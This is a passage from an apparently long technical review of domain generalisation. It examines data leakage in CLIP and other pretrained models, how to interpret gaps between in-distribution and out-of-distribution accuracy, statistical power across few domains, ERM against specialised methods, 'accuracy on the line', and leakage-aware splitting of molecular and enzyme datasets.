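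Testing on several domains also gives some idea of how much accuracy varies between new domains, but it requires datasets with more domains than most benchmarks have.

### Did CLIP generalise, or had it seen the target?

The same question is harder to answer for models trained on data from across the web. OpenAI's 2021 model CLIP learned from hundreds of millions of captioned images. It recognises objects in sketches, cartoons and paintings far better than earlier models trained on ImageNet photographs, and many researchers took this as a sign that it generalises to new domains.

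Mayilvahanan and others (2023) found exact or near duplicates of test images in CLIP's training data. When they removed images that closely resembled the test sets and retrained the model, it still did well, so duplicates did not explain its performance. But other sketches remained in the training data, and sketches are not a new domain for a model trained on millions of them.

Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, set out to remove an entire domain from the training data. They hand-labelled 19,000 images from LAION-200M, a public collection of about 200 million captioned images, and another 12,000 from the test sets, as natural images, renditions (such as drawings and paintings) or ambiguous. They used the labels to train and check classifiers that sort images by type, and set the threshold so that 98% of the images a classifier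 selected would be correct. At least 7.9% of LAION-200M, about 16 million images, were renditions, compared with at least 0.4% of ImageNet. The 2023 study had removed images similar to the test sets, but at least 6.4% of its remaining data were renditions.

They then trained CLIP from scratch on 57 million natural images and compared it with models trained on the same number of images from other mixtures. The table shows average accuracy on natural and rendition test sets, after removing test images of the wrong type.

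| Training data (57 million images) | Natural test images | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Natural images, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of LAION-200M | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Removing renditions from the training data cut accuracy on renditions by more than half but did not reduce accuracy on natural images. On most rendition test sets, the natural-only model was about 0.4 times as accurate as a model trained on random images, and this ratio barely changed between 4 million and 57 million training images. The filter also removed many ambiguous images, which could have caused the gap between the first and third rows. The second row controls for this. Adding renditions back closed the gap without restoring the ambiguous images.

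CLIP's success on renditions was mostly success in a seen domain. Renditions made up at least 8% of the source mixture, so the test is closer to subpopulation shift than to domain generalisation. Some generalisation remains, because 17.8% accuracy is far above chance on test sets with hundreds of categories. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also found that a model trained on more natural images needs fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on them. They tested only one pair of domains but expect the same for others.

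Several test sets were mixed too, with at least 5% of their images coming from the other type. One was ImageNet-R, which is meant to contain only renditions. Before cleaning, the natural-only model scored 22.0% on renditions, about four points higher than afterwards. Natural photographs in a rendition test set are easy for a model trained on photographs.

### Testing pretrained models without retraining them

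Most laboratories cannot afford to retrain CLIP, and the training data for many web-scale models are not public. In *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild*, Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025) propose two cheaper tests.

The first replaces a few familiar benchmarks with 33 datasets at varying distances from the source. Son and colleagues fine-tune CLIP on ImageNet and score each target dataset by its distance from ImageNet, averaging one measure for the images and one for the category names. Fine-tuning helped less on datasets with higher scores (correlation −0.76). The image measure alone had a correlation of only −0.10, compared with −0.61 for the category names. The correlation therefore comes mainly from whether the target has new categories. New categories are a difficulty in practice, but a different one from recognising the same categories in a new domain.

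In the second test, Son and colleagues try to make CLIP forget a domain. They train a small classifier to tell the pictures in DomainNet from random noise, and train CLIP's image network to make the two hard for the classifier to distinguish. At the same time, they train CLIP on 595,000 other captioned images to preserve its general knowledge. The table compares the original model, a control trained only on the captioned images, and the model trained to forget.

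| Test data | Original CLIP | Control | After forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet clipart | 64.3% | 67.0% | 53.0% |
| DomainNet sketches | 57.9% | 57.2% | 45.5% |
| DomainNet photos | 80.5% | 80.7% | 73.3% |
| ImageNet | 54.2% | 52.0% | 48.8% |
| Average of the 33 target datasets | 51.1% | 49.7% | 45.5% |

Compared with the control, accuracy fell by 14 points on clipart and 12 on sketches, but also by 4 points on the 33 datasets that Son and colleagues did not try to remove from the model. The model still recognised more than half of the clipart. It is a damaged version of a model that has seen clipart, and measuring how close it is to one that never saw any would require the retraining that the method is meant to avoid.

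Son and colleagues then fine-tuned this model on ImageNet. Several methods designed to keep CLIP robust did well on test sets close to ImageNet but lost accuracy on more distant ones. One of them, MIRO, reached 74.1% on ImageNet but 33.2% on ImageNet-R, where the model had scored 52.7% before fine-tuning. Such methods work by staying close to the pretrained weights, so it makes sense that they do worse when those weights contain less information about the target.

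Son and colleagues also describe a third approach, from Teterwak and others (2024). It leaves the model unchanged and splits the test images by how well the model learned them in pretraining. Researchers can then check whether a method also helps with images the model had not learned.

### Should benchmarks ban pretraining?

One objection to these precautions is that real users do not take them. A hospital that needs a tumour detector will start from the best pretrained network it can get, so a benchmark that forbids pretraining tests systems nobody would build. Most domain generalisation datasets are also too small for training from scratch. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz warn that restricting modern techniques reduces the compute that experiments need but makes them less realistic. Mucsányi and colleagues add that at a large enough scale, whether a case is new may not matter. For example, a face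 recognition system trained on everyone in the world would not need to generalise to new people.

This objection is right when the question is whether a particular model will work, because pretraining on similar data is then a legitimate advantage. It fails when the pretraining data cover the benchmark's target but not the user's. Web collections contain millions of sketches, for example, so a high score on sketches is accurate for sketches but a poor guide to performance on a scanner or staining method whose images have never been online.

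The answer also depends on what researchers want to compare. Yu and colleagues advise using the strongest available weights to get the best target accuracy, but weights with less leakage to find out which training method learns most from the source domains. In WILDS, Koh and colleagues ask for standard models and no outside data on the main leaderboard, and list submissions with extra pretraining data separately. Even so, the standard model for wildlife photographs starts from ImageNet weights, though this gives every method on that task the same advantage.

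For scientific use, a better precaution than a ban is to choose a target that was as new to the pretrained model as the user's data will be. Researchers can search public pretraining data for the target domain, but the CLIP experiments show that searching for duplicates is not enough, and near-duplicates are a separate problem in molecular data. If the pretraining data are secret, the safest target is a set of measurements that were still unpublished when the model's training ended.

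## What a domain generalisation score shows

Even when no information about the target has leaked, a model may score low in a new domain because the shift hurt it or because the domain is harder, in which case a model trained there would also do badly.

Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) report results that separate the two in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* One task is to recognise actions from video and sound recorded in three kitchens. They trained a model on two kitchens, tested it on the third, and compared it with a model trained on data from the third kitchen.

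| Test kitchen | Trained on the other two | Trained on the same kitchen | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.5% | 60.2% | 2.8 |
| 2 | 61.2% | 76.1% | 14.9 |
| 3 | 60.7% | 76.8% | 16.1 |

Models trained in other kitchens scored about equally badly in every kitchen. In kitchen 1, a model trained locally did hardly better, so the low score there mostly reflects a hard kitchen or too little local training data. In kitchens 2 and 3, local training raised the score by about 15 points.

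Write $A(S\to T)$ for the accuracy of a model trained on the source and tested on the target. The usual gap between in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy splits into two parts:

$$A(S\to S) - A(S\to T) = \big[A(S\to S) - A(T\to T)\big] + \big[A(T\to T) - A(S\to T)\big]$$

The first bracket is the difference in difficulty between source and target. The second is the performance lost by training on the wrong distribution, provided both models had similar amounts of data. Only the second measures the effect of the shift, and estimating it requires labelled target data for training.

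### Five in-distribution comparisons

Koh and colleagues describe five ways to get an ID score to set against the OOD score.

| Comparison | Training data | Test data | Same test distribution as the OOD score? | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test-to-test | Target | Target | Yes | Needs as much labelled target data as there is source data |
| Mixed-to-test | Source and target mixed | Target | Yes | One model has to fit both, so the ID score may be too low |
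| Train-to-train | Source | Source | No | The target may be harder or easier |
| Average | All groups | All groups, not just the worst | No | Some groups may be harder than others |
| Random split | Random part of the pooled data | The rest of the pool | No | The pool may be easier than the target |

WILDS never uses the test-to-test comparison, because the source holds most of the benchmark's data. It uses mixed-to-test where possible. Train-to-train is a reasonable substitute when many similar domains, such as the wildlife cameras, are split at random into training and test sets, since neither set should then be harder.

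| Dataset and measure | ID comparison | ID score | OOD score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheat heads in new fields, accuracy | Mixed-to-test | 63.3 | 49.6 | 13.7 |
| Land use, worst-region accuracy | Mixed-to-test | 48.6 | 32.3 | 16.3 |
| Wealth in new countries, correlation | Mixed-to-test | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Genetic changes in new laboratory batches, accuracy | Mixed-to-test | 39.8 | 29.9 | 9.9 |
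| Tumours at a new hospital, accuracy | Train-to-train | 93.2 | 70.3 | 22.9 |
| Animals at new cameras, F1 score | Train-to-train | 47.0 | 31.0 | 16.0 |
| Code completion, accuracy | Train-to-train | 75.4 | 67.9 | 7.5 |
| Toxic comments, worst-group accuracy | Average | 92.2 | 56.0 | 36.2 |
| Product reviews, 10th-percentile accuracy | Average | 71.9 | 53.8 | 18.1 |
| Activity of new molecules, average precision | Random split | 34.4 | 27.2 | 7.2 |

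The wheat task is to find the heads of wheat plants in photographs of fields. The training images come from Europe and the test images from North America. Farmers in some regions sow wheat more densely, and crowded heads are harder to pick out, so a low score in North America could be due to denser fields alone. In the mixed-to-test comparison, a model that also trained on some of the North American images reached 63.3% there, 13.7 points more than a model that trained without them. Denser fields can't explain this gap, because both models were tested on North American images. If anything, the gap understates the effect of the shift, because the mixed model had to fit both continents.

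The 22.9-point gap for tumours has no such control. Koh and colleagues measured the 93.2% accuracy at the training hospitals, and hospital 5 may have harder slides. Moving one of hospital 5's slides into the training set raised accuracy there by about 12 points, as described earlier, so harder slides can't explain that part of the gap. The other 10 or so points might come from harder slides or from having only one hospital 5 slide to learn from. The 93.2% is also too high, because the patches used to measure it came from the training slides.

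In the land-use data, the size of the gap depends on the comparison. Ordinary training reached 57.4% in the worst region on images from the training years, so a train-to-train comparison gives a gap of about 25 points. A mixed-to-test comparison gives a gap of 16 points. The later images are probably harder, though some of the 9-point difference may arise because the mixed model had to fit both periods.

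### Protein binding: a gap nobody could interpret

Koh and colleagues considered a genomics dataset for WILDS but left it out, for reasons that apply to many scientific datasets. Regulatory proteins help control which genes are active by binding to particular sites on DNA. These sites differ between cell types, even when the cells share a genome, because a protein joins with different partners in different cells and each combination recognises different DNA sequences. Biologists want to predict the binding sites in cell types where nobody has measured them.

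In the ENCODE-DREAM challenge, an open competition, models predicted whether a protein binds to each region of the genome in a given cell type, using the DNA sequence and a measurement of how accessible the DNA is in that cell type. The best entries did significantly worse on new cell types than in cross-validation within the training cell types, and researchers attributed the gap to distribution shift.

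Koh and colleagues looked more closely at two proteins, using 14 genome-wide binding maps from different cell types. They generally found a gap here too, but it was hard to interpret. None of their models did well on all the cell types at once, even when trained on all of them. The cell types also differed a lot in difficulty, judged by how well models did when trained in-distribution, so the size of the gap depended heavily on which ones they held out.

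If a model fails on a cell type even after training on it, a low score when that cell type is held out is no evidence about generalisation. Koh and colleagues suspect that their models or inputs were too limited to capture the variation between cell types. The same sequence can be bound in one cell type and unbound in another, so unless the difference shows in the accessibility signal, $P(Y|X)$ changes between cell types, as it may have between the schizophrenia trials. Measuring another property of the cells might fix this, but a new training method could not.

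They also left out datasets whose shifts reduced performance only slightly. Models recognised objects in photographs taken from cars about as accurately in new weather and new places as in familiar ones, and several shifts in Amazon and Yelp reviews caused only modest losses. Because the datasets were chosen for their large gaps, the table above is not an estimate of how much performance usually drops in a new domain.

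### How few domains limit the evidence

The earlier calculation for three hospitals left out the variation between patients, which adds to the uncertainty when test sets are small. Suppose a detector's true accuracy varies between hospitals with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and researchers test it on $n$ patients at each of $k$ hospitals. If $s$ is the standard deviation of the result for a single patient, the standard error of the average accuracy is

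$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2 + s^2/n}{k}}$$

With five hospitals and $\sigma = 10$ points, the standard error can't fall below $10/\sqrt{5}$, or about 4.5 points. For a detector that is right 80% of the time ($s$ = 40 points), the standard error is 4.8 points with 100 patients per hospital and 4.5 with 100,000. At 4.5 points, a 95% interval that allows for the small number of hospitals extends about 12 points either side of the average, so a measured accuracy of 80% is compatible with a population average from 68% to 92%. Testing 100 patients at each of 20 hospitals would give a standard error of 2.4 points with 2,000 patients in total, compared with 500,000 for five hospitals with 100,000 each.

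A spread of 10 points between hospitals is realistic. The tumour detector's accuracies at hospitals 4 and 5, 84.9% and 70.3%, have a standard deviation of 10.3 points. Two hospitals are a very poor basis for this estimate, especially as Koh and colleagues chose hospital 5 for its unusual slides. The official test uses only hospital 5, so it can't measure the spread between hospitals. The 6.4 points that Koh and colleagues report beside their score of 70.3% is the variation in accuracy at hospital 5 between training runs. More runs would measure that accuracy more precisely but would add no information about hospital 6.

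The difference between two methods is easier to measure than either method's score, because both are tested on the same hospitals and much of the variation cancels. The precision of the comparison depends on how much that difference varies between hospitals. If one method leads by 2 points on average and its lead has a standard deviation of 3 points across hospitals, it takes about 12 hospitals for a 95% interval for the lead to exclude zero, and most benchmarks have fewer.

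In *A Controlled Evaluation of Curvature-Inspired Scalar Feature Scaling for Domain Generalization*, Gupta and Sethi (2026) tested a method that multiplies a network's features by a learned number for each source domain during training, an idea loosely inspired by curved geometry. They compared ordinary training (ERM), the full method and four partial versions on four image datasets, with four target domains per dataset and four random seeds, for a total of 384 training runs. They chose every checkpoint using only source data.

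| Dataset | ERM | Full method | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS (artistic styles) | 85.9% | 84.9% | −1.0 |
| VLCS (four photo collections) | 77.2% | 76.4% | −0.8 |
| OfficeHome (styles of everyday objects) | 70.2% | 68.5% | −1.7 |
| Terra Incognita (wildlife locations) | 47.1% | 44.2% | −3.0 |

ERM was better on all four datasets, by 1.6 points on average. The main test treats each dataset as one observation. If the two methods were equally good, each difference would be equally likely to have the opposite sign, which gives $2^4 = 16$ equally likely patterns of signs. Only two of these (all negative and all positive) give an average as far from zero as the one observed, so $p = 2/16 = 0.125$, the smallest p-value possible with four datasets. The smallest possible would be 0.0625 with five datasets and 0.031 with six.

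Counting the 16 combinations of target and seed within a dataset as separate observations would allow $p$-values as low as 0.00003. But the four seeds for each target all test the same domain, so Gupta and Sethi averaged over seeds first. A more familiar calculation, which assumes that the dataset differences are normally distributed, gives a 95% interval from −3.2 to −0.04. This just excludes zero, but four differences are too few to check the assumption, and Gupta and Sethi had declared the exact test their primary one. After correcting for two comparisons, they claim no evidence of a difference.

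Even a few datasets can show that a difference is small. Learning a separate number for each source domain was 0.13 points worse than learning one shared number, with a 95% interval from −0.53 to 0.27, where negative values mean that separate numbers did worse. Gupta and Sethi conclude that the two approaches are equivalent to within one point on average over these four datasets, though they chose that margin after seeing some of the results.

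Researchers could easily misread the deficit. One partial version of the new method used its training code with the numbers frozen and all the extra loss terms switched off, and it was also about 1.7 points worse than ERM on average. That code differs from the ERM code in details such as how often it updates the network's running averages. The deficit seems to come from those details, and the rescaling itself made almost no difference.

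### Ordinary training against specialised methods

Most comparisons under equal conditions have favoured ERM, as Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found with DomainBed. Koh and colleagues trained the specialised methods CORAL, IRM and Group DRO on WILDS.

| Dataset | ERM | CORAL | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals at new cameras | 31.0 | 32.8 | 15.1 | 23.9 |
| Tumours at a new hospital | 70.3 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 68.4 |
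| Genetic changes in new batches | 29.9 | 28.4 | 8.2 | 23.0 |
| Activity of new molecules | 27.2 | 17.9 | 15.6 | 22.4 |
| Wheat heads in new fields | 51.2 | – | – | 47.9 |
| Toxic comments | 56.0 | 65.6 | 66.3 | 70.0 |
| Land use | 32.3 | 31.7 | 30.0 | 30.8 |
| Wealth in new countries | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| Product reviews | 53.8 | 52.9 | 52.4 | 53.3 |
| Code completion | 67.9 | 65.9 | 64.3 | 65.9 |

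The only clear gains are on toxic comments, the one pure subpopulation shift. Even there, CORAL and IRM gained because the versions Koh and colleagues used sample the small groups more often. In several other rows, the differences are smaller than the variation between runs. But IRM's drops in score on animals, genetic changes and molecules are far too large to be due to chance.

Evidence from 2026 is more mixed. Dong and colleagues tested ERM and eight specialised methods on the kitchen recordings and on three other kinds of data: actions performed by humans, animals and cartoon figures, faults in motors, and sentiment in video clips. They trained 7,402 networks, gave every method the same hyperparameter search and selected models on source data. The table shows average accuracy on the target domains when the models used all the inputs, such as video, sound and motion.

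| Task | ERM | Best specialised method | Weakest specialised method | Trained on the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions in a new kitchen | 63.0% | 68.1% (SimMMDG) | 63.7% (RNA-Net) | 74.5% |
| Actions by a new kind of figure | 67.9% | 71.4% (CMRF) | 68.1% (RNA-Net) | 91.7% |
| Motor faults in new operating conditions | 69.9% | 78.2% (MOOSA) | 69.1% (MBCD) | 99.9% |
| Sentiment in a new collection | 65.6% | 66.6% (MOOSA) | 60.0% (NEL) | 75.2% |

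Dong and colleagues conclude that specialised methods give only marginal gains. This fits the sentiment results, where half of those methods did worse than empirical risk minimisation (ERM). Each score is an average of three training runs. If runs vary with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between two such averages has a standard error of 1.2 points, so a one-point lead could easily be noise.

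The motor result is stronger evidence of a gain over ERM. MOOSA, which trains the network on extra puzzles such as predicting one kind of signal from another, beat ERM by between 6.8 and 9.1 points in each of the four operating conditions. Four of the eight specialised methods (MOOSA, CMRF, JAT and RNA-Net) had higher averages than ERM on all four tasks, though RNA-Net's lead was always below one point. Four results in the same direction again give $p = 0.125$ at best, and choosing these four methods after seeing the results weakens the evidence further. Rankings also changed between tasks. MBCD was the best method for recognising kitchen actions from video and sound, and the worst for motor faults.

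The last column gives the accuracy of a model trained on the target, which makes the remaining gaps easier to interpret. For motor faults, this accuracy is almost 100%, so nearly all of ERM's 30-point shortfall is due to the shift. For sentiment, it is only 75%, so a score of 66% is 9 points below what training on the target achieves.

*Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (Napoli and Borin, 2026) reports similar results on a larger scale, from more than 410,000 experiments. The study tested ERM and twelve other training objectives, which rarely beat ERM consistently. Changing the network's architecture gave the clearest gains of any single component. Combining components often worked better than using them separately, but which combination worked depended on the network and the shift.

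They also compared checkpoints chosen on source data with the best checkpoints in hindsight. For the most complete combinations, selecting on source data captured 53% of the available gain when the target was a new dataset and 26% when it was a new position on the body. Some of the remaining gain comes from luck on the particular target, which no selection rule could capture. All 410,000 experiments use the same ten target domains, built from eight sets of recordings, so the large number of experiments is little evidence of how the results would carry over to a ninth set.

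### What ERM's success means

No specialised method has reliably beaten ERM across datasets, which is good evidence that these methods don't work as a general solution to domain generalisation, but a method may still help with the shift it was built for. Group DRO helps when a model does badly on a small known group, and something in MOOSA seems to suit the motors. Koh and colleagues leave open whether any single algorithm can do well on all their datasets, and say that a large improvement on one type of shift would still be a substantial advance.

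ERM is also better than its simplicity suggests. Today it usually means carefully fine-tuning a large pretrained network. *Is Large-scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (2025) points out that strong pretraining has raised benchmark scores so much that it is unclear whether fine-tuning methods have improved. A team with limited time may gain more from a better pretrained network than from a new training objective.

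The benchmarks themselves could be the problem. Four target domains are too few to reveal differences of one or two points, so a real but modest improvement would look like a tie. Relying on shortcuts, the weakness that the methods are meant to correct, may also not lower a model's score on these domains.

### When ID and OOD accuracy rise together

Across many benchmarks, models with higher ID accuracy also have higher OOD accuracy. Miller and others (2021) called this pattern "accuracy on the line" because the models fall close to a straight line when one accuracy is plotted against the other, after a transformation that stretches differences near 0% and 100%. Many researchers took the pattern as a sign that harmful shortcuts are rare in practice, since a model that relied on one would gain accuracy in the source and lose it in the target.

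Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, draw the opposite conclusion. If the shortcuts in a benchmark's source data also work in its target, a model that exploits them scores well on both, so the benchmark can't measure robustness to shortcuts. They derive the conditions under which a shift exposes reliance on a shortcut, and prove that accuracy on the line disappears under those conditions.

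Coloured MNIST makes the argument concrete. Shape predicts the label correctly for 75% of images everywhere, and colour for 85% of the pooled source images. Suppose a family of models follows colour on a random share $s$ of the images and shape on the rest, and colour is right for $c$% of the target images. In percent, their accuracies are

$$A_{\text{ID}} = 75 + 10s, \qquad A_{\text{OOD}} = 75 + (c-75)\,s$$

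If $c$ is 80, a model that relies more on colour does better on both, so the models lie on a rising line and the benchmark ranks the models that rely most on this shortcut first. If $c$ is 10, the line falls steeply. Relying on colour lowers the target score only when $c$ is below 75.

Salaudeen and colleagues audited leading OOD datasets and found that most showed accuracy on the line. They recommend building tests from natural events that break a shortcut, such as a pandemic. The Stanford HAI article *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model that was trained to detect collapsed lungs on X-rays but had learned to look for the chest tube that doctors insert as treatment. If most patients with a collapsed lung at a second hospital also had tubes, the model would look robust there but would still miss the untreated patients who need the diagnosis.

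In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) later looked for such failures inside existing benchmarks. They trained between 710 and 4,200 varied models on each dataset and recorded which target examples each model got right. They then searched for subsets of the target examples on which models with higher ID accuracy did worse. To check that this pattern did not depend on the models used to find a subset, they measured the correlation between ID accuracy and accuracy on the subset using other models.

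For chest X-rays, they trained on four collections and tested on a fifth. The correlation between ID and OOD accuracy was 0.86 over all 71,433 target images but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000. The higher overall OOD accuracy of models with better ID accuracy therefore came from the other 23% of the images. For each dataset, the table gives the largest subset with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower.

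| Target data | Examples | Largest such subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from a new collection | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Toxic comments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Tumours, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS, one photo collection | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Tumours, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Terra Incognita, one location | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| PACS, sketches | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

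The search is designed to find negative correlations, but the small subset it found for PACS suggests that it would not find them in every dataset. Random subsets kept the positive correlation, and the images that models most often got wrong had a correlation near zero, so the search did not simply collect difficult images. People can also see what the images in some subsets have in common. In the wildlife photographs, the selected bobcats tend to be partly hidden or photographed in infrared, while the others stand in the middle of the frame in daylight.

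The check on other models uses the same images, so it does not show that new patients of the same kind would give the same result. Shortcuts are also not the only possible cause. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2025) found in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can be enough to make ID and OOD accuracy negatively correlated. Wrong labels in the target could have a similar effect, since a better model is more likely to contradict a wrong label. Salaudeen and colleagues said in their preprint that pooling different kinds of examples often produces accuracy on the line, but in the conference version they say that it "can".

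Some researchers argue that a correlation that holds across the whole target isn't spurious, and that a model is right to use it. If average error on that target is what matters, they are correct, and ERM's success on these benchmarks is real. The subsets matter when the next target may contain more of the cases where the shortcut fails, or when errors on those cases are especially serious. For the collapsed lungs, a useful test would need enough X-rays taken before treatment to report accuracy on them separately.

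## Whether a held-out group is new: molecules, materials and cells

Medical data usually come with recorded domains, such as the hospital where an X-ray was taken. Molecules and crystals rarely have such labels, so researchers create the domains themselves when they decide how to split the data. A chemist might keep all molecules with the same core on one side of the split, and a materials scientist might train on everything except compounds that contain oxygen. The test groups are then absent from training, as domain generalisation requires. But the training data may still contain close relatives of the test cases that were assigned to other groups, which makes the test much easier than it sounds.

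### How chemists split molecules and proteins

Chemists who find a promising molecule usually make many variants of it. Nael, Alakonda and Elokely (2026), in *Defining the Data set Defines the QSAR Claim*, point out that chemical datasets cluster around suppliers' catalogues, research campaigns and these series of variants. A random split therefore often tests only whether a model can interpolate between closely related molecules.

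The usual remedy is a scaffold split. A molecule's Bemis–Murcko scaffold is its ring systems and the links between them, without the side chains. As *Variational Quantum Attention for Molecular Graph Learning* (2026) describes it, software groups molecules that share a scaffold and assigns each whole group to the training, validation or test set. For proteins, researchers use sequence identity, the percentage of positions at which two aligned proteins have the same amino acid.

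| Split | What stays on one side | Closest setting |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Nothing in particular | None (in-distribution test) |
| Scaffold | Molecules with the same scaffold | Domain generalisation across scaffolds |
| Sequence identity | Proteins with identity above a threshold | Domain generalisation across groups of related proteins |
| Similarity | Clusters of similar molecules or proteins | Domain generalisation across clusters |
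| Time | Everything measured before a chosen date | Hybrid: new scaffolds, plus known ones in new proportions |

In practice, many of these tasks could be treated as domain adaptation. For example, a chemist who screens a fixed library of compounds already has all the structures and lacks only the measurements.

The drop in performance from a scaffold split varies a lot. *Feature Space Selection and Heterogeneous Effect Estimation for Blood-Brain Barrier Permeability* (2026) predicts whether compounds pass from the blood into the brain. The best model's AUC was 0.972 with random splits and 0.959 with scaffold splits. The confidence interval was about 2.4 times as wide with scaffold splits, because the data contain only 1,102 scaffold groups. *When Three-Dimensional Conformer Ensembles Improve Molecular Property Prediction Beyond Two-Dimensional Fingerprints* (2026) reports that prediction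 error rose by 38% on one dataset, from 1.083 to 1.492. Random and scaffold splits also have different test molecules, so harder test molecules may account for some of the change in each study.

Replacing one carbon atom in a ring with nitrogen creates a new scaffold, but may barely change the molecule's size, shape or behaviour. *A Systematic Survey and Benchmark of Deep Learning for Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) describes work by Guo and others on 60 cancer cell lines, in which scaffold splits made models look significantly better at finding active molecules than UMAP splits did. UMAP compresses many molecular features into a simple map that places similar molecules close together. The survey also reports Walters's objections that the map keeps only part of the similarity between molecules, and that UMAP clusters often differ greatly in size, which makes scores less stable.

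Zheng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scaffold Splits*, hold out the scaffold groups that lie in the emptiest regions of the data and have the most unusual physical and chemical properties. As a control, they use an ordinary scaffold split with matching proportions and numbers of groups. On blood–brain barrier data, one of their models ranked the most remote molecules worse than random guessing would. In the earlier example, an ordinary scaffold split made little difference for the same property. The models and data also differ between the two examples, so the contrast only suggests that holding out new scaffolds doesn't by itself ensure that the test molecules are very different from the training molecules.

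The hardest split is not necessarily the most realistic. According to the survey, Sheridan found that splits with very dissimilar training and test molecules gave estimates that were too pessimistic, and that training on older data and testing on newer data came closest to real use. Most public datasets lack the dates needed for such a time split, and *Analyzing Learned Molecular Representations for Property Prediction* (2019) supports scaffold splits as a substitute. In data from the drug company Amgen, older and newer molecules shared fewer scaffolds than the two halves of a random split. The study also found some evidence that time splits can be harder than scaffold splits.

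### Splitting as an optimisation problem

Joeres, Blumenthal and Kalinina (2025), in *Data splitting to avoid information leakage with DataSAIL*, let a computer search for the split that puts the least similarity between training and test data. Let $\pi$ be a rule that assigns each cluster $x$ of data points to a fold (training, validation or test), and let $\kappa(x)$ be the number of points in the cluster. The leakage of the split is

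$$L(\pi) = \sum_{\{x,x'\}:\;\pi(x)\neq\pi(x')} \mathrm{sim}(x,x')\;\kappa(x)\;\kappa(x')$$

The sum runs over all pairs of clusters in different folds. Suppose a dataset has three clusters, A with 60 molecules and B and C with 20 each. The similarity is 0.5 between A and B and 0.1 for the other two pairs. Using B as the test set gives a leakage of 0.5 × 20 × 60 + 0.1 × 20 × 20 = 640. Using C gives 0.1 × 20 × 60 + 0.1 × 20 × 20 = 160, so C is the better test set.

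Minimising leakage alone would put all the data in one fold, which gives a leakage of zero. DataSAIL therefore requires each fold $i$ to contain at least $(1-\epsilon)\,s_i\,n$ of the $n$ data points, where $s_i$ is the share the user asked for and $\epsilon$ is a tolerance. A similar condition can keep the proportion of each class, such as toxic and harmless molecules, about equal across folds.

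Joeres and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every large case quickly, so the software uses an approximation.

1. Compute the similarity between every two data points. For small molecules, a common choice is Tanimoto similarity, the number of structural features two molecules share divided by the number that either of them has.
2. Group the data points into a fixed number of clusters.
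3. Use integer linear programming, a standard optimisation technique for yes-or-no decisions, to find the assignment of clusters to folds with the least leakage.
4. Assign every data point to the fold of its cluster.

Clustering makes the problem manageable by reducing the number of pairs to consider, from about 50 million for 10,000 molecules to 1,225 for 50 clusters. On Tox21, a set of toxicity measurements, about 50 clusters gave good splits, and more than 150 brought no improvement.

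Some datasets describe pairs, such as a drug and a protein it may bind to. The simplest precaution for these is a cold-drug split, which puts all measurements of a drug in the same fold. *Rethinking the generalization of drug target affinity prediction algorithms* (2025) lists it among the common choices. DataSAIL can separate similar drugs and similar proteins at the same time, but it has to discard pairs that combine a training drug with a test protein, or the reverse, because they fit in neither fold. If 80% of drugs and 80% of proteins go to training and the measurements are spread evenly, the training set gets 64% of the pairs, the test set gets 4%, and 32% are discarded.

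In experiments by Joeres and colleagues, splits with less leakage generally led to larger drops in test performance. On binding data for 15,477 drugs and 12,718 proteins, every model did worst when both the drugs and the proteins were unlike those in training.

They warn that such a split is too pessimistic for a model that will be used on molecules similar to its training data. The result also depends on the similarity measure, which the user has to choose to match the intended generalisation. For example, a split that separates similar molecules can still put data from the same laboratory on both sides. And because $L(\pi)$ is a total, a split can have low leakage even if a few test molecules are nearly identical to training molecules.

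### Enzymes and their substrates

An enzyme is a protein that speeds up a chemical reaction by binding a molecule, its substrate, and transforming it. Several models predict whether a given enzyme acts on a given small molecule, with published AUCs of 0.956 to 0.972. Their shared dataset contains 12,010 proteins but only 1,354 small molecules. The dataset's original split removes test enzymes with more than 80% sequence identity to a training enzyme, but does not separate the small molecules.

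In *Information leakage in enzyme-substrate prediction*, Atabaigi Elmi, Joeres and Kalinina (2026) retrained four of these models on several new splits, mostly made with DataSAIL. Each split used 70% of the data for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing. The table gives the test-set AUC.

| What the split separates | ESP | ProSmith | FusionESP | OmniESI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enzymes above 80% identity (original split) | 0.930 | 0.954 | 0.955 | 0.944 |
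| Clusters of similar enzymes | 0.887 | 0.889 | 0.912 | 0.876 |
| Identical small molecules | 0.565 | 0.792 | 0.724 | 0.587 |
| Clusters of similar small molecules | 0.548 | 0.555 | 0.550 | 0.561 |
| Clusters of both | 0.516 | 0.530 | 0.543 | 0.545 |

All five splits are domain generalisation in some respect, but they support different claims. The models work fairly well for new enzymes acting on familiar molecules, but do little better than chance with unfamiliar molecules. In the last row, always predicting "not interacting" was right 73.3% of the time, more often than any of the four models.

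Separating both kinds of cluster also discards data, which could have lowered the scores by itself. To check this, Atabaigi Elmi and colleagues split the remaining data by the original method. FusionESP then reached 0.944, so the smaller dataset explains very little of the drop.

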